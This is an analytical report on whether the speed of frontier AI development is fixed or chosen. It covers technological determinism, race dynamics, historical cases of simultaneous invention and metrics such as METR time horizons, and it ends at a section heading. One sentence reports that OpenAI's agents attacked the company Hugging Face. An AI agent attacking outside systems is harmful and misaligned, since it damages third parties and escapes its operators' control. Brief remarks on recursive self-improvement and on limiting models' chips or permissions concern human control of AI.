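# Is the Speed of AI Development a Choice? Competition, Restraint and Deliberate Goals in AI Research

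## The question, and the words it needs

People who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether anyone controls how fast it advances. Some hold that rivalry between companies and states, or the nature of technology, sets a speed that no one can change. Others hold that the speed results from decisions by executives, investors, researchers and governments, who could decide differently. The disagreement is decades old, but it has become practical because the heads of two leading AI companies now want limits on the work they lead.

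Both made the request on 30 November 2026, within hours of each other, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, went first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to slow the most advanced work and disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then asked in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Neither company proposed to stop. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered the same night that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven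 days earlier, after what UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) described as the largest public offering in history, so the company now has outside shareholders who may want it to hurry.

### The vocabulary

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts the weights automatically, and running this procedure is called *training*. For the language models behind Claude and ChatGPT, training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text, and the procedure corrects the weights after its errors. UA.News calls this the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a scoring method grades the attempts, and the procedure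 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 his team there first saw results that made them confident they could scale up the training of "reasoning models", which work through their own chain of thought.

*Compute* is the computing power that all this consumes, in practice specialised chips running in data centres. A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not any customer can buy it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and frontier companies are those that build such models. *Pace* is how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow. It differs from how fast companies release products or the public adopts them. A company that withholds a finished model from sale but uses it to build the next one has slowed its releases without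 changing its pace.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them across most of it. Definitions of AGI differ, so two people who disagree about whether it is inevitable may have different systems in mind. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for example, defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a higher bar than matching them and closer to superintelligence.

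*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. It comes in degrees. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human developers from the full form, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, uses the term only for the full form. The full form would change how people could control the speed of AI development. As long as people do the research, they can in principle do it more slowly. If models did all of it, people would have to control the speed from outside the process, by limiting the models' chips or permissions.

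### Four questions that "inevitable" runs together

A person who calls advanced AI inevitable may be answering any of four questions: whether anyone will build it, what kind they will build, how fast they will build it, and who will decide. Knowing the answer to one does little to answer the others.

Casar's proposed ban concerns whether superintelligence should exist. Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable", two claims that need different evidence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, the remaining obstacle would be how to bind them. If he said no, as Mowshowitz presumes he would, his case against a pause would rest mainly on the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and only secondarily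 on rivals in China.

What kind of AI to build is also open to argument. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) points to systems built for a single purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and FourCastNet, which predicts the weather. It describes the current dominance of general-purpose chatbots as "a deliberate shift" away from such tools. AlphaFold shows that another kind of AI was technically available, but it leaves open whether specialised tools could have attracted the same money. When Amodei asks *how* to build AI, he is instead asking how carefully developers train a general model, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone could think general-purpose models are unavoidable and still believe that their safety depends on their developers.

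A *pause* stops some or all frontier development for a time. *Pacing* holds the growth of frontier capabilities to a chosen rate without stopping it. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US Treasury official, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will invent it sooner or later. He concludes that anyone who accepts this must regard an indefinite pause as impractical. But an invention that somebody is bound to make could still arrive in two years or in thirty, so people who accept that it is coming may still have considerable freedom over when. The hope behind pacing, as Martin puts it, is to add enough drag for people to get safeguards right in the meantime.

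People who agree that someone should slow AI development may still disagree about who should do it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to leaving the remedy to the industry. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Altman wrote, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. But society is not a body that can make decisions, so someone still has to specify whether the word means a legislature, a regulator, an agreement between governments, or a handful of companies acting in society's name.

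### Three positions

*The path and the speed are fixed.* Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that people's choices hardly alter. Three leaders of OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, came close to this view in 2023 when they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". In the same sentence they also cited the size of the benefits, the yearly fall in cost and the growing number of developers. Those reasons are about incentives, which laws and budgets can change, so only the remark about the path is strictly determinist. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, academic specialists hold that societies shape their technologies, while almost every influential American who talks about AI describes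 it as an independent force. Its example is Senator Bernie Sanders, although he is also Casar's partner in the bill to ban superintelligence, which treats AI development as something law can change.

*The speed could change, but competition takes the choice away from any single actor.* Competitive pressure is the loss of money, staff, influence or security that a developer expects if it slows down and its rivals do not. Martin compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, from game theory. Suppose each company would rather that both slow down than that both race, but a company that slows alone loses the market to its rival. Racing is then the better move whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. States may face the same problem, and Amodei's insistence that authoritarian governments must not build AI first is an argument of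 this type. Many people who hold this position want limits that bind everyone. OpenAI, for example, asks for shared standards because caution otherwise puts a developer at a disadvantage. The position depends on whether companies and states really face the payoffs that the dilemma assumes.

*The path and the speed result from choices that people can make differently.* "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," writes Karpf, who argues that emerging technologies follow money and that regulation helps decide where the money goes. He sees the race as a product of policy, since governments have left a few companies free to run it. Amodei, who works in the industry, says that the risks depend heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the chance of disaster is not fixed. Karpf's argument concerns what governments could do to the whole industry, and it gives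 a single company little help in predicting what would happen if it slowed down. Amodei believes that a single company can influence others by its example, though he also wants a law.

### What it means to have a choice

A chief executive who says "we have no choice" may mean that no other option exists, that the other option would hurt the company too much, or that taking it would make no difference to the world. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

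Suppose all the shops on a street have started opening on Sundays, although most of the owners would prefer a day off and the residents would prefer a quiet street. The manager of a chain store has no choice, because her contract obliges her to open. A bookseller who owns his building can afford to close, but the street would be as noisy as before, because his customers would walk to the bookshop at the other end. The supermarket draws most of the Sunday crowd, and if it closed, the smaller shops would soon find opening not worth the wages. But it has heavy debts and a competitor across town, and a month of closed Sundays might ruin it. If the town council ordered every shop in the area to close, the street would be quiet, and each shop would lose less than if it closed alone, because no rival could take its Sunday trade.

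AI developers are in an analogous position, with larger stakes and worse information. It is hard to deny that they can slow down, since Anthropic has postponed a training run and OpenAI has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. Both companies survived. It is unclear whether they could survive a delay of a year, or whether their actions made anyone outside the two companies safer.

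*Unilateral restraint* means slowing down or holding back without a promise that rivals will do the same. Much of the dispute is about how it affects others. The bookseller's restraint had no effect on anyone else. Amodei claims that Anthropic's conduct does influence other companies, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, job candidates tell rival companies which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and the rivals take an interest in it. He concedes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The net effect on the world could therefore be good or bad, and his account of recruitment is not enough to show which.

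The same distinction applies to OpenAI's 2023 statement. Altman and colleagues wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They were describing how drastic stopping would be and whether it would work, so they conceded that the option exists. Their claim is also only about stopping, so it does not show that slowing down would require such a regime. By November 2026 OpenAI had declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. OpenAI can only mean this if it thinks it could choose not to build superintelligence.

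### Weizenbaum's charge

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distrusted the belief that technical and social developments are inevitable because he thought it relieved everyone who truly believed it of responsibility. In 1966 he had released ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist, and was alarmed by how readily users confided in it. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he called inevitability a myth and a tranquilizer for the conscience. He argued that there are always people who do the work and could refuse to. He directed this argument at his colleagues, whom he accused of depending on military research money during and after the Vietnam War, and, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts, he wanted scientists to "learn to say 'No!'"

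His book also distinguishes deciding from choosing, a distinction that Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is a computation that someone could program, while choosing comes from judgment, which considers things that can't be calculated. In these terms, a company that sets its speed by predicting what its rivals will do next is deciding. It would be choosing if it first asked what speed it thought was right.

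Something like the tranquilizer appears in recent politics. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, lists "AI is inevitable" among the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. A vice-president of the chip maker NVIDIA suggested that no one could limit the technology that already exists. Altman told the senators that AI could either be released gradually, so that people could adjust, or be built in secret and released all at once. The study objects that there were other options. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause AI would not work. The study observes that such an assumption makes legislating easier, presumably because a legislator who holds it need not consider the hardest measures.

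Weizenbaum's charge does not settle the facts, though, because a convenient belief can still be true. Blumenthal may have been right that a pause was unworkable in 2023, even if the thought was a relief to him. The opposite belief can be convenient too. An executive who insists that everything depends on the choices of those who build AI is also giving people a reason to trust the builders, and himself in particular, which is roughly Karpf's complaint about Amodei. Weizenbaum does establish that anyone who pleads necessity should carry the burden of proof, because they are asking to be excused.

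This report tests the claim that the speed of AI development is not a choice. It examines, in order, the theory of technological determinism, the decisions that contribute to AI's speed, the logic of races, the history of other technologies, the companies' own conduct, and China's likely response to an American slowdown. It then uses the room for choice that remains to frame two practical questions, which are what goals have done for AI research so far and how people could choose a goal and a speed, measure them and enforce them.

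## Testing the claim that technology takes a fixed path

The fullest recent case for a fixed path is *The future of AI is already written* by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely will arrive no matter who refuses to build it, so a developer can only choose between speeding it up and waiting for somebody else to do so.

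They argue that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites exist, and that societies with no contact with each other arrive at the same technologies. They also argue that people can hold a technology back only when something else does its job about as well. Since nothing else does the job of AI that replaces workers, they conclude that nobody will manage to hold it back.

Luke Drago answered the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism* in October 2025. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to work on behalf of individual people. The reply compares the Mechanize position to the religious doctrine of predestination and complains that it leaves nobody to blame for what they build. Workshop Labs and Mechanize are both selling something that their founders' arguments favour.

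### Do inventions arrive once they are possible?

Barnett and colleagues describe technology as a tree of dependencies. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before someone had learned to grind lenses. As evidence that these dependencies determine when inventions appear, they point out that separate people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining.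 For AI, Barnett and colleagues use the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Drago agrees that when one technology makes another possible, many clever people notice at once, but he denies that this fixes the order in which technologies are developed. He argues that a society can still decide what to work on next with the knowledge it has, and he sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. He also lists inventions that people neglected or lost. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but built no carts. Greek craftsmen in the second century BC made a geared machine for astronomical calculations, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe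 for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

The wheel is a weaker example than it looks. Some historians explain the missing carts by a lack of suitable animals, and Drago replies that the Incas had llamas. But the Incas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the people who made the wheeled toys, so his example doesn't show that anyone had both the animal and the wheel and declined to combine them. His better reply is that people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and the Maya had built long, straight, paved causeways to push one along. A useful idea can evidently go unused for centuries, which is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's claim that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" when conditions are right.

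The evidence for the second step is the meeting of the Spanish and the Aztecs in 1519. Their ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Drago answers that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states, because they lacked the competition that produces states. Some of the similarities are also less independent than they appear. Both peoples used zero, for instance, but Europeans had learned it from India through Arabic mathematics.

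The dates matter more than the exceptions. Scribes in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and the earliest known writing in Mesoamerica is more than two thousand years younger. It is reasonable to call this convergence on the scale of human history, but that means a technology can arrive two thousand years later in one place than in another and still count as convergence. Such evidence supports the belief that people would have reached advanced AI sooner or later from many starting points, but it can't be used to predict how quickly AI will develop over the next ten years.

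### Technologies that have no substitute

The obvious objection to Mechanize's claim is that people have stopped technologies before. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also make electricity. They think the claim should be tested on technologies that have no substitute. Nuclear weapons are their main case, since many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They add the printing press, industrial machinery and strong encryption, which governments tried and failed to contain. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they argue that any competitive benefit to a country would take many decades to appear, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

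Drago notices that this narrows the claim from inventions in general, which were supposed to follow from their prerequisites, to those with a decisive advantage, which are now the only ones said to be unstoppable. He also uses the energy example against the claim. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal when governments and investors first backed them, and subsidies kept them going until they could. He says people pushed AI forward in the same way. Google published the research behind today's language models although it could have made more money by keeping it secret. Donors funded OpenAI in its early years without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed.

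The narrower claim is an improvement, and renewable energy does not refute it, because people there chose between substitutes, and Barnett and colleagues already allow for choice in that case. The example does show that public money can create a new substitute. Drago hopes to do the same with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, though he admits he can't guarantee it will work. His history of AI is more damaging to Mechanize, because it suggests that a few decisions brought general AI closer. He overstates how much closer when he says decades. His evidence is that experts' forecasts have shortened since 2020, but forecasts also shorten when forecasters correct earlier mistakes.

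Drago also objects that no evidence could count against the Mechanize thesis. If a technology spreads, its advantage must have been decisive, and if it doesn't, the advantage must have been small or the world must need more time. The objection is fair when someone infers the advantage from the outcome, but it is possible to judge the advantage beforehand. A historian could list the technologies that governments once expected to bring a quick and overwhelming advantage, that had no substitute, and that at least one state could afford. She could then count how many nobody had built thirty years later. A few clear cases would refute the thesis. Barnett and colleagues come close to judging the advantage beforehand with cloning, since anyone could have predicted that its benefits would be slow. But they also allow "many decades, if not centuries", which is too long for their readers to see the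 claim fail.

The last step, from the absence of a substitute to full automation, rests on an example about cleaning. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist people while its abilities are limited, and to replace them in the long run because replacement is cheaper. They add that any country that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind. Drago replies that assistive tools have more customers than automation, so their makers can learn faster. This might keep people competitive for a while, but it is a guess about markets that do not yet exist. Even if Mechanize is right about the cost of labour, its warning applies to countries that refuse to *use* AI. A country could use existing models in every office and factory while slowing the development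 of more capable ones, and the cleaning example does not show how much it would lose by doing so.

### Competition between societies

Barnett and colleagues refer to "unavoidable economic incentives", but they say little about how these could prevail in a society that wanted something else. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in 2015. He first complained that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, which hides several different claims. Some are about autonomy, meaning that technology develops by its own logic whatever people intend. Others are about influence, meaning that technology reshapes the societies that use it. A person can accept that cars transformed cities and still deny that anything forced people to build so many cars.

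*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, endorses technodeterminism, but mainly as a claim about how technology influences society. For example, rice farming needs shared irrigation, so it encourages collective control, while wheat suits family farms. By the same reasoning, the reply predicts that governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour may stop treating them well. Someone who believes technology has this much influence has more reason than most people to care which technologies arrive and how quickly.

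Dafoe called his mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Suppose a new weapon or farming method makes states stronger or richer, and some neighbouring states adopt it while others refuse. The adopters conquer the refusers, outgrow them, or frighten them into copying, until every surviving state has the technology, including those whose people disliked it. The process resembles natural selection among societies, and nobody has to want the result. Dafoe treats it as a special case of a broader theory of selection that also allows for the view that social groups shape technology. He thinks each view can be right under certain conditions, most prominently depending on the scale of analysis. Competition may override most individual choices over centuries and among many societies, but those choices may explain nearly everything that happens in a single industry over a few years.

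This is the best theoretical support available to Mechanize, but it applies to the pace of AI only under three conditions. First, those who refuse a technology must be exposed to competition. *Water Above the Ocean* mentions the Amish, who still live without much modern technology, presumably because they live inside a powerful state that no one is about to conquer. Second, the penalty for refusing must arrive before the refuser can change its mind. A kingdom that rejected firearms for a century might not get a second chance, but a country that slowed its AI research for a year could start again, unless that year were enough for a rival to gain a lasting advantage. We can't tell from the general theory whether AI offers such an advantage. Third, the competitors must be unable to agree to stop competing. Organisms under natural selection can't make such agreements, but people sometimes can,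 and the theory of races deals with when this is feasible.

### The bicycle, and who has a say

Sociologists who study technology usually start from the opposite assumption, that a technology could have developed differently. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the example of the bicycle in the late nineteenth century, when many different machines could equally have been called bicycles. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains the puzzle of how one of them came to be "the bicycle" while makers abandoned the others. Pinch and Bijker answered with two ideas. *Interpretative flexibility* means that different social groups see different things in the same object. Young sportsmen admired the machine with the enormous front wheel because it was daring, while many other riders thought it was dangerous. *Closure* is the process that ends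 the disagreement, after which the winning design looks as though it had always been the obvious one.

Their history of the air-filled tyre illustrates both ideas but also suggests a limit. Its supporters first offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders on air tyres began winning races. The racers then decided that it was a device for going faster. People had to settle what the tyre was for, but they did so through competition, and the faster tyre won. A determinist could tell almost the same story, which fits Dafoe's view that selection can cover both theories.

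Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, found another gap in the original framework, which largely leaves out structure, such as the organisations and economic arrangements that give some groups more influence than others. Many groups disagree about what a good AI system is, and Ghosh and colleagues are right that general-purpose chatbots were never the only option, but the groups that own the data centres have much more influence over the outcome. The social construction of technology therefore shows that the present design of AI could have been different, but not that anyone who dislikes the design can change it.

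Langdon Winner, a political theorist, wanted to understand why people feel that technology is out of control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he argued that people often adjust their goals to fit the tools and organisations they already have, and so give up control through habit. He later called this "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. He also criticised the social constructivists for studying the groups that influenced a design while overlooking those that were never heard. Dotson (2015) extends Winner's account of how determinist beliefs affect politics to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley idea that inventors should not have to ask permission before they release something. On this view a technology can be unstoppable in practice because everyone assumes that it is. This is hard to change, since people would have to abandon the assumption at roughly the same time.

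### From "eventually" to "at this speed"

The essay by Barnett and colleagues ends with a recruitment notice. Drago thinks this shows that they don't really believe the outcome is certain, since they would then have no need to hire anyone to bring it about. This is not quite right, because people can be certain that a technology will arrive and still want it to arrive sooner. But hiring people for that purpose only makes sense if development can be sped up, in which case it can probably be slowed down too.

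Barnett and colleagues, who offer the most determined recent defence of inevitability, accept that the pace is open to choice. They write that barriers will "only delay the inevitable" and that delaying a technology, or regulating its use, may be possible. Their final section argues that people should speed automation up because the benefits are large, which would be pointless if the speed were fixed. Their argument is mainly against people who want to prevent full automation for ever.

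In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the "Technological Completion Conjecture", a careful version of the belief that someone will eventually build any possible technology. It holds that, unless people effectively stop scientific and technological development, they will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere.

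Bostrom's conjecture does not specify when any technology will arrive. He says that directing research funds can bring some capabilities sooner, and he allows that if history were run again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all. A long pause in AI would still meet his condition, which concerns science and technology in general. Someone could therefore accept the conjecture and still think a fifty-year pause was possible. The claim that someone will build advanced AI at this speed whatever we do needs the further premise that another developer is close behind and will carry on regardless.

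Simultaneous invention, which Mechanize uses as evidence for determinism, is a way to measure how close behind the next developer is. Suppose that several developers are working on the same thing and would finish at times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on. If the first *k* developers give up and the others carry on as before, the invention is delayed by *t*ₖ₊₁ − *t*₁. For example, suppose that four companies would reach some level of capability in January 2027, May 2027, January 2028 and January 2031. The delay is four months if the leader abstains, a year if the first two do, and four years if the first three do. Adding one more company to an agreement can therefore add much more delay than the leader's restraint achieves alone.

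By this measure, Bell's abstention would have delayed the telephone very little. For the jet engine, the delay depends on which milestone matters. Von Ohain's engine ran only a month before Whittle's, but it powered an aircraft in August 1939, and Whittle's did not do so until May 1941. If von Ohain had given up, the first jet flight might have come as much as 21 months later. The two years between the arrival of enough computing power and the training of GPT-4 measure how long the first developer took to use the opportunity, but they don't show when a second developer would have done so.

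The historical record is also biased. Once news of an invention spreads, anyone else working on it stops or copies it, and historians never find out when they would have finished. If the next inventor was ten years behind, the case looks like a discovery that only one person made. Merton's pattern may well be real, but lists of famous simultaneous discoveries will still make the typical gap between inventors look shorter than it was.

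The calculation also assumes that the leader's abstention doesn't affect the other developers. But AI companies read one another's papers, study one another's products and hire one another's staff. If the followers depend on the leader's work, they slow down too, and the delay is longer than *t*₂ − *t*₁. The delay is shorter if the leader's investors and researchers move to a rival. If a single company in a close race abstains, months seem a more plausible guess for the delay than years, which is a problem for anyone who wants one company to stop by itself.

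A delay of months may still be worth having. *Water Above the Ocean* compares the route to automation with British colonies' routes to independence. Britain was going to lose its empire anyway, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. The paper argues that faster development gives a society less time to prepare, and that anyone who wants to speed it up has to show that the gain is worth the risk. It also counts the lives that new technology would have saved as a harm of delay, and opposes a unilateral halt to American AI. Its disagreement with Mechanize is about whether the company's founders may treat the speed as somebody else's responsibility.

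### Forecasts that depend on a theory of history

Fixed-path arguments about AI usually come with a forecast, such as a date for AGI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that these forecasts depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. The two camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and how to recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

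The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. But he thinks each curve gives way to a steeper one, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks that progress as a whole is also an S-curve and that we are now somewhere in the middle of it. The early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so the same history fits both views. Work in economics cited by Fisher and Severini complicates the question further, because it suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new idea takes more effort than the last.

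Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that none of these questions is open to scientific proof. In 2005 Modis predicted from an S-curve that internet use would level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet, so his prediction was testable and failed. Short-term forecasts of AI progress can also be tested. Their point is much stronger for claims about the whole course of technology, because no result in the next few years could decide between Kurzweil and Modis.

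Fisher and Severini also argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Companies and governments that expect AGI soon want to be first, so they invest more and take more risks, and their rivals do the same. This adds a step to Dafoe's mechanism that a purely biological comparison would miss, since societies react to the competition they expect. However, a company that stops believing in the race still has to compete with rivals that believe in it.

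Governments may encourage the same belief. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite a comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable. Once a government has invested on that basis, it needs the investment to pay off. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that rival camps in the AI debate also present AI as inevitable, whether they fear extinction, want faster progress or study present harms. Their evidence, one text from each camp, is more mixed. By their account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, so it can't believe that AI's path is fixed. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, thinks that communities can refuse the technology.

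### Questions to ask of any claim that AI is inevitable

- What exactly is supposed to be inevitable: a broad capability, a particular kind of system, or the widespread use of that system?
- By what date, and what would show that the claim was wrong? A claim without a date can't justify a schedule.
- Who would build it next, and how far behind are they? If they depend on the leader's work, the gap is larger than it looks.
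- How many developers would have to hold back to gain a useful delay, and could they agree to do so?
- How large is the advantage to whoever gets there first, how soon would it arrive, and could anything else provide it? The answer should not rely on knowing how the story ended.
- Is the speaker trying to make it happen sooner? Anyone who is must think that the speed can change.

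## Breaking the speed of AI down into decisions

Nobody sets the pace of AI directly. Models become more capable because companies buy chips, hire researchers, collect data and run experiments. To judge how much of the pace is a choice, we need to know how people measure it, which inputs it depends on, and who could supply less of each input.

### How people measure the pace

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming and research, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each one. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes a person all day.

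The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or grown by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take them eight hours or more, so most of the times for the longest tasks are guesses.

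Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that models have almost as much trouble with tasks that take people two minutes as with tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may reflect how the scale measures difficulty.

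METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while judgment lagged behind coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would choose a research direction.

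Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, so it depends less on any one collection of tasks, but a point on that scale has no meaning by itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that stricter standard, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours on METR's chart in early 2026.

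Both measures exclude models that companies do not release. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI, which includes them. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent speed from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its former rate. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late or not at all.

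OpenAI has proposed a third measure, *perplexity*, which captures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It applies only to pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A regulator who relied on perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

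### The inputs and the people who supply them

The table gives the main inputs to frontier AI. The rates for computing power and algorithms are common round estimates of the trend over several years. AI's own contribution has no standard measure, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how heavily the company's staff use coding agents, models that write and run programs on their own. In October, the median researcher had $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices.

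| Input | Recent growth | Who decides | How quickly they could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training compute of the largest models grows about 4 to 5 times a year | Boards, investors and lenders; chip makers; grid operators; governments that issue permits and export licences | Days to reassign chips, months to cancel orders, years to expand supply |
| Algorithms | About 3 times a year, measured by the compute they save | Executives and research leaders | Days to stop a project, but nobody can withdraw an idea that has spread |
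| Data and training environments | Text datasets grew several-fold a year until companies mostly stopped publishing their size; no comparable figure exists for environments | Research leaders and data suppliers; courts and legislators on copyright and privacy | Days to stop using them, months to build good ones |
| Researchers | Companies publish no comparable counts | Executives, investors and the researchers themselves | Weeks to move people to other work, months to hire |
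| AI's own research work | Median use per researcher at OpenAI rose 62% from September to October 2026 | Executives who set budgets and permissions | Hours |

Training environments affect which capabilities improve and how fast. An environment is a set of reinforcement learning tasks and a method for scoring them. Scoring is easy when a program either passes its tests or fails them, but hard when someone has to judge whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Easy scoring helps explain why models improved so much at coding and mathematics. A company that wanted slower progress in hacking and faster progress in medicine could start by changing which environments it builds, although general programming skill would still carry over to hacking.

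Researchers can also change what they work on without leaving their company. OpenAI reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to put more staff time into this work, and the shift took months. It has not published enough for anyone to calculate how much capability research it gave up.

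### Physical limits

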